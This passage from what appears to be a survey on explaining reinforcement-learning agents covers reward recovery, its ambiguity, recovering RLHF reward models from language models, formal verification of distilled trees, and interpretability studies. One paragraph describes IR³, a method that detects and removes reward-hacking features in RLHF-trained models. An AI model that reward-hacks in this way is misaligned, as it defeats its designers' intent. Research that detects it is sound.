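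Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the new environment changes an action's outcome, the recovered reward for that action could be anything, however well it fits the old behaviour. In the original corridor, for example, the robot never remains empty when it arrives in cell 0, so its behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for that outcome.

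### An agent that may pursue its aim badly

The methods described so far fix in advance a model of how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without that assumption. For example, a robot that turns back at 6 units, and so misses one push on every trip, may be a competent robot whose reward includes keeping a unit in reserve, or a flawed robot whose reward counts only pushes.

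They describe an agent as a pair, a reward and a *planner*, which is a function that turns rewards into policies. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, since some planner connects the two. Three absurd pairs always fit:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that produces the agent's policy whatever the reward is
- a reward of 1 for each action the agent actually takes, with a planner that maximises only the next reward
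- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises the next reward

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair of reward and planner that fits the policy does not work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The three absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy, because they can be built from it with a few extra instructions. A realistic account of an agent's aims and its particular weaknesses contains more information, so it needs a longer program. Reversing the signs of both reward and planner also gives a pair with the opposite aim and about the same program length. The argument depends on the programming language, and they make it only for "reasonable" languages.

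It is easier to tell whether an agent has a different aim or pursues the expected aim badly when the agent is a trained network rather than a human, because researchers know the training algorithm and can measure how well the network does on the training reward. But the question still arises when a network fails in an unfamiliar situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people have to add assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) propose a way to add them without assuming perfect rationality. The researcher fixes some parts of the planner and uses behaviour to infer others, such as how flexible the agent's decisions are or how optimistic its beliefs are. Jarrett and colleagues argue that a reward alone wouldn't show, for example, how aggressively a doctor treats patients.

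Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, relax a different assumption, that the reward stays the same throughout an episode. Their algorithm divides trajectories into segments and finds a reward for each of several intentions. They tested it on a simulated agent in a 5 × 5 grid that heads for a far corner but may give up and return after hitting a barrier. Two rewards predicted its behaviour better than one. It would also be plausible to describe the battery robot with two rewards, one for reaching cell 5 and another for reaching the charger, although the robot was trained on a single reward.

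### Narrowing the choice

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. This gives a definite answer, but for the robot it would tend to favour the penalty, because the penalty lowers the return of policies that let the battery run flat. A more principled approach is to observe the agent in several environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant if the agent follows the maximum-entropy model.

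*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that in one environment, each possible assignment of values to states corresponds to exactly one reward that explains the policy. A second environment gives another set of candidate rewards, and the true reward must be in both sets. Comparing the sets fails to identify the reward if the environments are too alike. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this happens when one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way.

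The larger problem for explaining a trained network is that the theorem requires optimal behaviour for the same reward in both environments. A network trained in one corridor may do badly in another. Retraining it in the second corridor would require the training reward and would produce a different agent.

Fu and colleagues instead require the reward to depend only on the current state. Such a reward generally cannot contain a shaping term, because a shaping term depends on where an action leads. They prove that this restriction is enough to recover the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment meets a technical condition on how its states are connected. The robot's true reward depends on the action, so the theorem does not cover it, though a reward of 1 for every step that starts in cell 5 would lead to the same loop.

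AIRL was tested in random environments with 16 states, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state. It recovered this reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but recovered a shaped version when the learned reward could also depend on the action. After the transitions were changed, a policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one trained on the shaped reward did little better than random actions.

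The restriction also helped in larger tasks. In a maze, only the state-only version of AIRL reliably led a new policy to the goal after the researchers moved a wall. They also recovered a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. With a policy trained on the recovered reward, the ant crawled forwards on its other two legs and scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward.

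These results show that the recovered reward captured much of the task, but not that it predicts what the original agent would do. GAIL had copied the ant's behaviour almost perfectly in the original environment, but when Fu and colleagues put this copy into the damaged body, it didn't move forward at all and scored −58.8. The original agent would probably have failed too. A recovered reward is therefore a better guide to what an agent might learn to do in a new environment than to what it will do there without further training.

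The restriction can also reduce fidelity in the original environment. The table gives the returns of new policies on three unchanged tasks.

| Task | Agent | AIRL, state and action | AIRL, state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,537.9 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,811.2 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 |

If the true reward is known, a fair comparison has to ignore harmless differences, such as those from shaping. The robot's true and shaped rewards look very different when compared number by number. *Calculus on MDPs* gives a rule for picking one representative from each group of rewards that differ only by shaping. Once each reward is replaced by its representative, the distance between the robot's true and shaped rewards would be zero, while the reward with the penalty would still differ from them. Such distances help test a method on agents with known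 rewards, but they can't show which group an unknown reward belongs to.

### Language models trained with human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and a language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the agent, the text so far is the state, and the next piece of text is the action. Outsiders rarely have access to the reward model, so recovering it from behaviour could help them audit the language model.

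Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to write less toxic text, using a reward model that they knew. To recover a reward, they compared non-toxic outputs of the trained model with toxic outputs of the earlier model. The recovered reward was

R(o) = w · h(o) + b

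where h(o) is a list of numbers by which the original model represents the output o internally. Only the weights w and the constant b were learned. The loss was twice as steep when the toxic text got the higher reward.

The recovered rewards classified 84.2% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, slightly better than the original reward model. As with trees that outscore their agents, this suggests that the recovered rewards are good but also that they differ from the original. Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new models on the recovered rewards. The table gives the probability of toxic text on a standard set of prompts, with the spread over 15 runs.

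| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original reward | 6.7 ± 0.4% | 22.2 ± 1.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2 ± 1.0% | 22.3 ± 0.6% |
| Reward recovered after poor RLHF | 16.5 ± 3.2% | 23.6 ± 0.5% |

Training the smaller model with the recovered reward reduced its toxicity about as much as training with the original reward. The larger model provides weaker evidence because the original training had hardly changed its toxicity. Two equally toxic models can also write very different answers, so comparing toxicity tests performance more than fidelity.

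The ambiguity appeared here as well. The algorithm produced a new reward in each of 60 rounds, and eight of those examined classified text about equally well but for different reasons. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength, because users can choose the reward that suits their purpose. That may be useful for training another model, but an auditor can't use the method to tell which of these rewards shaped the model being audited.

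They also describe the linear form as readable, but that would require features with a clear meaning, and the individual numbers in h(o) have none. *IR³* (2026) addresses this problem with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal representation into features that people can often name. The method infers a reward from how RLHF changed a model's behaviour, splits it into such features, and checks them for signs of *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high reward in ways its designers did not intend. It then retrains the model to remove the features that show such signs while keeping the useful effects of RLHF.

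*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) extracts rewards while training a language model to imitate example texts, mainly to improve the training rather than to explain a trained agent.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, get readable weights by choosing the features in advance. They use a model of polite speech from psychology, in which the value of a remark is

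ω₁ × informativeness + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × impression made

The last term measures how well the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. As in the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a remark grows exponentially with its value. Murthy and colleagues gave language models short scenes, such as one where a speaker must comment on a cake that deserves one star out of five, and asked them to choose among eight remarks. They then inferred the weights from the models' choices.

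Commercial models gave more weight to informativeness when they reasoned before answering. Murthy and colleagues also followed two open models through training with two sets of feedback and two algorithms. These weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the original model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the algorithm.

These weights are much easier to interpret than those of Joselowitz and colleagues, but the method can't discover an aim outside the three the researchers chose. The evidence for its accuracy is also modest. For the commercial models, the inferred weights predicted new choices with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random.

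## What can be proved about the student and about the agent

Agreement rates and returns come from samples, so they don't show what happens in unsampled states. A proof covers every state in a region. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe verification as determining whether every execution of a system meets a stated requirement or there is a counterexample, an execution that doesn't. They add that such a guarantee applies to a model of the system, not to the system itself. For most properties of an agent, the model has to include the environment as well as the policy, because these properties depend on where the agent's actions lead.

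### From a student to constraints

Many of these proofs use a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. For the battery robot, let c be the cell and b the battery level. The constraints for each step t are:

- **Policy:** if bₜ ≤ 5, go left; if bₜ > 5, go right.
- **Movement:** going left makes cₜ₊₁ = cₜ − 1, and going right makes cₜ₊₁ the smaller of cₜ + 1 and 5.
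- **Battery:** bₜ₊₁ = 15 if cₜ₊₁ = 0, and bₜ − 1 otherwise.

Two more constraints require that the robot starts in cell 0 with 15 units and that its battery is flat in another cell at some step. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the robot is safe for the number of steps encoded.

Each leaf of a decision tree gives one if-then constraint, whose conditions are the tests on the path to that leaf. Rules translate the same way, except that each rule in an ordered list also needs the condition that no earlier rule applies. Each branch of a program gives a constraint, and a sum over the last five readings is written as ordinary addition.

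A proof for unlimited time needs an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, that no step can break, and that rules out failure. For the robot that turns back at 5, the invariant is that the battery level is at least the cell number:

1. At the start, 15 is at least 0.
2. If the battery is above 5, the robot goes right and still has at least 5 units afterwards. No cell number is higher than 5, so the condition still holds.
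3. If the battery is at 5 or below, the robot goes left. Either it reaches cell 0 and recharges, or the battery level and the cell number both fall by 1, and the condition still holds.

A flat battery in cells 1 to 5 would break the condition, so it never happens.

The second step of the proof fails for the student that turns back at 4 units. In cell 5 with 5 units left, the robot pushes again, which leaves 4 units for the five-step walk back to the charger. In the counterexample, the robot starts at the charger, reaches cell 5 with 10 units and pushes six times. Its battery runs out in cell 1 after 15 steps, so a check of only the first 14 steps would have missed the failure.

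Finding the invariant is the difficult part. "The battery is not flat away from cell 0" is true throughout the loop, but it doesn't work as an invariant because a robot in cell 5 with 1 unit of charge satisfies it and breaks it one step later. The solver would report that state as a counterexample even though the robot never reaches it.

Networks are harder to check than trees because they contain many more cases. The robot's network has 128 hidden units. If these are rectified linear units (ReLUs), each outputs zero for a negative input and passes on a positive input unchanged, so a single decision has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, compared with two for the tree. Solvers can rule out large groups of combinations at once, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of units. Trees also become harder to check over longer periods, since two leaves allow up to 1,024 sequences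 of actions over ten steps.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network controller into an equivalent tree, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network. It compares encoding all the steps in one formula with working out the reachable states in short stages. The stages are often easier to compute, but their errors add up, so the result may include states that the controller can't reach. An exact tree needs separate leaves wherever the network's formula changes, so it may be much too large to read.

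### VIPER's proofs

Bastani and colleagues verified four properties of VIPER's trees.

| Property | Conditions of the proof | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The player never loses a toy version of Pong | Perfect bounces; a minimum vertical speed for the ball | Under 5 seconds |
| The pole in cart-pole does not fall | First ten steps; linearised dynamics | 1.5 seconds |
| The cart and pole settle at the goal | Starts very close to the goal; polynomial approximation of the dynamics | 3.9 seconds |
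| Small changes to the state do not change the action in Atari Pong | Five states chosen at random | Under 3 seconds per state |

In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent. The proof must show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so that the argument can be repeated forever. The 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that the proof succeeded if they either added a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in that situation or made the paddle one unit longer.

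The cart-pole proof covers only ten steps of a 200-step task and assumes that all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero. Its linear approximation is accurate while the pole is nearly upright.

Stability is a stronger requirement, because the system must settle at the goal as well as keep the pole up. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, although both had perfect scores. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained another tree to copy a classical controller that uses the known dynamics. They proved this tree stable with a Lyapunov function, a measure similar to energy that is positive everywhere except at the goal and always decreases as the system moves. The new tree is a better controller, but it doesn't explain the original network.

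For the fourth property, they computed how far the features of a state could change before the tree chose a different action. This requires finding the point closest to the state in each leaf with a different action. Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time, checked a neural network on the same states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It also measured the distance less precisely. The network was not the tree's teacher, so the result only compares the speed of the two checks. Checking this property requires no model of the game, but it doesn't show that the chosen action is good.

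### Proofs over longer periods

Like the robot that fails at step 15, a cart-pole controller can pass a ten-step proof and still fail later. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained new VIPER trees and selected three with nearly perfect returns. All three passed the ten-step check, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and two had real failures within that time. One of these two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure.

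Their verifier tracks whole sets of states:

1. Enclose all possible start states in a box.
2. Cut the box along the tree's thresholds, so that the tree takes the same action throughout each piece.
3. Apply the dynamics to each piece and enclose the result in a new box.
4. Drop any box that lies inside another with the same action.
5. Check whether any box extends into the forbidden region, and repeat from step 2.

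The new boxes are slightly too large, so the tree is safe if none of them touches the forbidden region, but it may still be safe if one does. The number of boxes can also grow until the computer runs out of memory.

VESPA uses the failures as counterexamples to retrain the tree, starting new episodes from states that led to them. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, while the average return fell from 496 to 423. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. On the continuous version of Mountain Car, the tree had to reach the goal within 200 steps. None of the original trees did so from every starting position, but after retraining, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably did. The same procedure without the counterexamples succeeded in 46.

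These trees began as SYMPOL policies, which are trained without a teacher. Retraining a distilled tree this way would make it safer but could also make it a worse copy of the agent.

### Programs and controllers with memory

Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property for their racing programs. The first limits sudden changes. If the last few changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next.

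A reader can check this by hand from the acceleration program shown earlier. The largest constants that multiply changes in engine speed are 48.79 and 3.97, so these changes contribute at most (48.79 + 3.97) × 0.006, or about 0.32. Switching the target between 0.40 and 0.44 adds 3.97 × 0.04, or about 0.16. The sum over five readings adds about 0.002, for a total of about 0.48.

The second property is that the acceleration command stays between −54.53 and 53.03 when sensor readings are in their normal range. Verma and colleagues concede that this is not very useful, because the simulator restricts commands to a much narrower range. Neither proof uses a model of the car or the track, so neither shows that the car stays on the road.

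Controllers extracted from recurrent networks can support stronger conclusions if a model of the environment is available. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) extracts finite-state controllers with a variant of Koul and colleagues' method and combines each controller with a finite model of its task. Each state of the combined system pairs an environment state with a controller memory state. For the robot without a battery gauge, the machine's seven states, six cells and 16 battery levels make at most 672 combinations. A model checker then calculates the exact probability of success by solving linear equations.

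If the result is not good enough, the method checks the controller's decisions in the states responsible. If those decisions are almost random, the network needs more training. If the controller is confident but wrong, it gets more memory.

In the largest task, the agent had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved at random. The model had 160,000 states. A controller with nine memory states succeeded with a probability of 0.98, and the whole procedure took about 2.3 hours, including ten rounds of retraining. Carr and colleagues describe their controllers as within 2% of optimal, but on two of the smaller tasks the expected cost was 9% and 10% higher than a conventional solver's. The probabilities apply to the extracted controllers and only approximate those of the networks.

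### How far network verifiers have come

In 2018, Verma and colleagues could not verify their racing network. It had three layers of 600 units, while Reluplex had only been tested on networks up to 300 units wide. Networks of that size are now common in verification benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a comparison of 13 tools on networks with up to 138 million parameters. Three of the benchmarks concern control:

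| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Average time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | About 2 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing compared with linear formulas | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 15 minutes |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 27 seconds |

These are time limits, so they show what the organisers consider feasible, not how quickly the tools finish. They also can't be compared directly with Reluplex's times on Pong, because the properties differ.

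Most of the benchmarks test a property of a single pass through a network, such as whether its output stays within a range for all inputs in a small region. Proving a controller safe for 200 steps means tracking 200 passes and the dynamics between them. The quadrotor benchmark avoids tracking every step by using a Lyapunov function, but its network is tiny, and another small network stands in for the real dynamics. Rounding is another problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. The organisers had to revise their rules for counterexamples that depend on tiny numerical differences.

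These advances weaken the case for distilling an agent only to verify it, because a direct proof about the agent's network doesn't depend on how well the student copies it. Small trees still have an advantage when the proof has to cover many steps.

### Does a proof about the student apply to the agent?

A proof or counterexample for the student does not automatically hold for the agent. The fault in toy Pong was in the tree. Bastani and colleagues note that the original network did not fail in the same situation, but they could not rule out other faults in it.

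If the environment is deterministic and actions are continuous quantities, one can calculate how far the two may drift apart. Suppose agent and student start in the same state, and define three numbers:

- e is the largest difference between their actions in any state.
- K is the most that the next state can change per unit of change in the action.
- L is the Lipschitz constant of the agent's closed loop. If the agent acts in two states that are a distance d apart, the next states are at most Ld apart.

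Let dₜ be the distance between the agent's state and the student's after t steps. If the agent acted in both states, the results would be at most L dₜ apart. Replacing the agent's action in the second state with the student's changes the result by at most Ke. Therefore

dₜ₊₁ ≤ L dₜ + Ke

Since d₀ = 0, repeating this gives

dₜ ≤ Ke(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) = Ke(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1)

for any L other than 1. With L = 1.1, K = 1 and e = 0.01, the limit is 0.16 after ten steps and 11.6 after 50. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1, because the system corrects small deviations.

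A safety proof for the student also applies to the agent if the student always stays further from danger than this limit. In the first case, a margin of 0.2 is enough for ten steps, but 50 steps would need a margin of 11.6, which may be larger than the safe region. The formula is also useless for an agent that switches abruptly between actions. If the battery level were continuous, the robot would move in opposite directions from two almost identical states on either side of the threshold, so L would have no finite value.

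Fidelity is usually an average over visited states, while e is the largest difference over all states, so tests of fidelity do not determine e. If student and agent agree in all of 1,000 randomly drawn states, we can be 95% confident that they disagree in less than about 0.3% of states from the same source. This result does not limit how large those disagreements are, and it does not apply to states from elsewhere, such as those off the robot's loop.

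A network verifier can provide e. The aircraft-taxiing benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' report comes from work that replaced a network controller with a set of linear formulas, each with a margin of error. For each formula, the verifier has to prove that the network's output stays within that margin of the formula's output throughout the formula's region. The formulas serve the same purpose as the rules in ORCAID.

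Once the margins are proved, the long-term analysis can use the student with an unknown disturbance of up to e added to each action. The analysis then covers the agent's behaviour too, provided the margins hold in every state that the disturbed student can reach. This is more useful than the drift formula because it doesn't need L, and the verifier only has to analyse one pass through the network at a time. However, a student simple enough to read may need margins so large that the analysis can no longer rule out a failure.

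### Other ways to get a guarantee

The simplest solution is to deploy the student instead of the agent. The proof then applies to the policy in use, though the student may perform worse than the agent.

Another approach is to learn a simplified model of the environment together with the student. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) trains a mapping from states to abstract states, along with the abstract model's transitions, rewards and policy. Training penalises differences between the next abstract state the model predicts and the abstract state the mapping assigns to the real next state.

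Bounds for such models generally depend on the error per step. If errors in the reward and in the predicted future value add up to at most δ per step, the two returns differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 per step can lead to a difference of 0.1 in return. The guarantee covers only the distilled policy, so a guarantee for the original network again needs a separate argument.

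An abstract model that is too coarse can also cause false alarms. For example, the battery robot's two-node graph allows the robot to go right for more than ten steps and strand itself, so a model checker would report a danger that doesn't exist.

A *shield* leaves the network in control but blocks actions that are too risky. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compute the risk of each action from a known model, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, and then sort states into four classes. For the robot in cell 5, a state with 6 units of battery would be *safe*, because both actions still allow it to get home. With 5 units, the state would be *critical*, because only going left is safe. With 4, it would be *dangerous*, because no action gets the robot home. A state with a flat battery would be *unsafe*.

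One decision tree shows which class a state belongs to, and a second shows which actions the shield allows there. If the user asks why an action is forbidden, a third diagram shows how that action could lead to a violation. In a simulated three-lane highway with variable speeds, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries, and a single tree for it had 555 nodes. With the new method, the first tree had 57 nodes and the second-level trees averaged 45. These trees explain why some actions are forbidden, but not why the network prefers one allowed action to another.

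If the whole model is known, it may be possible to build a small tree without a network. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) starts from an optimal policy and ignores states where the choice doesn't matter. It fits and prunes a tree, then uses a model checker to confirm that the tree's value is within ε of the best possible. In a small grid task, the exact tree had 33 nodes. Ignoring irrelevant states reduced it to 21, and allowing a loss of 0.001 reduced it to five.

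With ε = 0.01, the smallest trees had at most 15 nodes in 30 of the 38 benchmarks, and in 18 of those 30 they had only one node. A one-node tree consists of a single action, with a random choice when that action is unavailable. Some of these results therefore show that the task was easier than it looked. In one protocol, for example, every schedule succeeded with probability 1.

The guarantee from Kinská and colleagues covers value, not behaviour, so such a tree could satisfy it without being a faithful copy of a trained agent.

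### What a proof about a recovered reward could mean

A recovered reward doesn't choose actions, so a proof about it has to concern the policies that are optimal for it. In a finite model, one could prove that the agent's policy is optimal for the reward by checking that no action in any state has a higher Q-value than the agent's choice. This confirms that the reward fits the behaviour, but a reward of zero everywhere would also pass the check.

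A more informative proof would show that every policy with a high enough return has some property. Suppose the robot's recovered reward is 1 for each push and −100 for running flat, with γ = 0.99. The best possible return starting from the charger is 33.3, and no policy can earn more than that from pushes. If the agent earns at least 32.3 under this reward, penalties reduce its return by at most 1 on average. Its probability of running flat, discounted for the time until it happens, is therefore at most 1%.

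This proves something about the agent itself, but only if its return is known exactly or has a proven lower bound. An average over test episodes could miss rare failures such as those in the cart-pole tree. The proof also applies only in the environment where the agent earned that return.

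## Measuring whether people can understand the student

A solver may take only seconds to check a decision tree that no person could follow. Researchers often describe how well people can follow a model by its *simulatability*, meaning how easily a person can work through it by hand. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton divided this into how hard it is to work out the model's action in a single state and how hard it is to read the whole model. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure each.

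A deep tree can do well on the first and badly on the second. Suppose a task has four inputs and two actions, and compare a full tree of depth 10 with a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each.

| Model | Work for one action | Length of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, depth 10 | 10 comparisons | 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves |
| Network, 4 + 4 hidden units | 40 multiplications, plus additions | 50 weights and biases |

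A person can use the tree to find an action in under a minute but would need hours to read every branch. The network fits on half a page, but finding each action takes all 40 multiplications.

### Time per action and size in bytes

Most papers on trees count nodes or leaves, as Ringer and Tokic do when they prune. This count measures only the model's size and can't be used to compare a tree with a network. Bastani and colleagues compared the two by how long it takes to prove something about each, but trees and networks need different solvers, so the times partly reflect the software.

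Kohler and colleagues measured each student's size in bytes and the time a computer needs to choose one action with it. They took published agents for 16 tasks: eight standard control tasks, four simulated robots, and four Atari games with object coordinates as inputs. They distilled these agents into about 40,000 students, only about 400 of them for Atari. The students were linear models, ordinary and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 16 units each.

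Before measuring, they rewrote each student as plain Python with every operation written out in sequence, which they call unfolding. Without this step, students of the same kind got nearly the same scores however many parameters they had. A tree with 128 nodes would have seemed about as readable as one with 4, which contradicts earlier studies with people.

DAgger produced better students than behaviour cloning on the control tasks and the robots, and Q-DAgger did best on Atari. The students almost always matched the agents' returns on the control tasks, but on the robots and Atari games, even students trained with the best method earned lower returns than the agents on average.

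The best kind of student depended on the task and the measure. Small networks tended to get the highest returns on the control tasks, and trees on the Atari games. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by time per action, but when measured by size, a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. When Kohler and colleagues weighed return against readability, a network offered the best compromise on the lunar lander and a tree on Pong.

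More readable students did not always get lower returns. On the lunar lander, students could become simpler up to a point without losing return, and on Pong the most complex students failed while simpler ones solved the game. Some fairly readable students also solved the half-cheetah, which has 17 inputs. None reached the 2,000 points that counted as solving Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, although larger trees might have done better. When the researchers fitted a model to predict readability from a task's properties, the number of inputs accounted for 81% of the predictive importance when readability was measured by time and 36% when it was measured by size.

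Kohler and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their method doesn't yet suit programs containing loops whose length depends on the state, because the unfolded size of such a program changes from step to step. Following an agent through an episode means repeating the work at every step, and some students finish in fewer steps than others, but adding up the time over whole episodes did not change the trade-offs. They did not test whether removing most of the weights would make linear models and networks easier to follow.

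A more basic limit is that a computer's effort differs from a person's. A processor multiplies two decimals almost as fast as it compares them, but a person does not. One of their examples, a linear policy for Mountain Car, chooses the action with the highest of three scores:

- left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
- no push: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63
- right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

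The program is short and takes only six multiplications per action. At position −0.5, it pushes left if the car is moving left faster than about 0.009, and otherwise nearly always pushes right. So the policy is roughly to push the car the way it is already going. But a person could read all nine numbers, or calculate a dozen actions, without noticing this.

The study also chose the best students of each kind by their return, so it shows how readability trades off against performance, but not how much fidelity a simpler student loses.

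### Tracing a model by hand

Silva and colleagues ran one of the first direct tests in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network. Participants worked out what each policy would do in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network, and finished significantly faster with them.

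The real difference is probably larger, because the researchers had simplified the network by removing its activation functions and limiting its weights to two values. Participants who saw the full network afterwards consistently said they would have given up. But the results cover only ratings and times, not how many actions people got right, and cart-pole has only four inputs. The trees were also trained directly rather than distilled, though this should not affect how hard they are to trace.

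In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) designed a similar test for the more complicated game Ms. Pac-Man. Fifty participants each traced a distilled tree in four trials, and the researchers recorded accuracy, response time and a trust rating. The tree's 16 inputs, or features, are numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. In one example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is 6.81 (above the threshold of 0.81), feature 7 is 0 (below 1.97) and feature 11 is 11.71 (below 20.08).

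Anyone who can compare decimals can trace this path without knowing where the ghosts are. Tracing therefore tests whether a person can carry out the model's instructions, which is all simulatability requires, but not whether they know what the policy is doing. The test also scores answers against the tree's action, which may differ from the agent's.

### Predicting the agent

Predicting what the agent itself will do is harder and more informative. The CAPS study of Mountain Car tested this with graphs and found that people did far better when the nodes had English labels. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested explanations based on small surrogate trees.

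The researchers first asked 30 people to explain the behaviour of agents in StarCraft II. Many of the 240 explanations mentioned a later action that the current one made possible, such as attacking after training soldiers. A decision tree doesn't show these later actions, so the researchers combined three models: a tree with only as many leaves as the agent has actions, a causal graph of the game, and a recurrent network that predicts the later action. A typical explanation from the combined models is that the agent trains marines because it has fewer than 18 units, and that this will enable it to attack and destroy enemy units and buildings.

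Ninety online participants watched short clips of agents in three scenarios and asked why the agents did or did not take certain actions. They then predicted what would happen next or, in one scenario, chose their own next action to help the agent. Each participant received no explanations in one scenario, causal explanations from an earlier method in another, and the new explanations in the third. The new explanations led to better results than either alternative.

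It isn't clear how much of this was due to the tree, because the new explanations also included a predicted later action. The method also omits any test in the tree that the causal graph does not connect to the action, so an explanation can leave out a feature that the tree used. Finally, the tree predicted 97% of the agent's actions in StarCraft II but only 68% for a two-legged walker, so even a person who understood the walker's tree perfectly would often be wrong about the agent's next action.

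Some studies rely on opinions instead of predictions. In an exploratory study for *CausalXRL*, experts used causal graphs, whose nodes were quantities such as the number of enemy barracks, to inspect strategies in a simple war game. Their feedback was positive, but that does not show that they understood the agent better.

### Language models as judges

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to compare ORCAID's rules with decision trees and Cubist's rules. Each judge answered 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave a final verdict. Seven questions came from a published checklist for explanations, and the other eight were specifically about rules and trees. The judges did not see how well the rules and trees performed.

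ORCAID won every verdict against trees in seven of the nine tasks and against Cubist in eight, and the remaining comparisons were ties. But the scores behind these verdicts are inconsistent. The tree for Mountain Car scored 2.1 and the tree for half-cheetah scored 3.0, although the half-cheetah tree is more than thirty times as large if these are the trees from the main experiment. ORCAID's half-cheetah rules scored 2.6 when compared with a tree and 3.5 when compared with Cubist's rules. The judges may have rated each model partly by comparison with the one beside it, in which case a score of 4 can mean different things in different comparisons.

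Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether these ratings agree with people's. They may not, because a language model can follow a long list of weighted sums that would tire a person. Bashir and others instead ask a language model to explain a program and measure how uncertain the model is about the text, assuming that clearer programs are easier to explain. Kohler and colleagues considered this too slow for large experiments.

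### Language models as writers

A language model can also turn part of a student into prose. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, do this in three steps:

1. Distil the agent into a decision tree with DAgger.
2. For the state in question, extract the path from the root to the leaf and write out its tests in a fixed format.
3. Give a language model this path, the agent's action, a description of the task and some example explanations, and ask it why the agent acted as it did.

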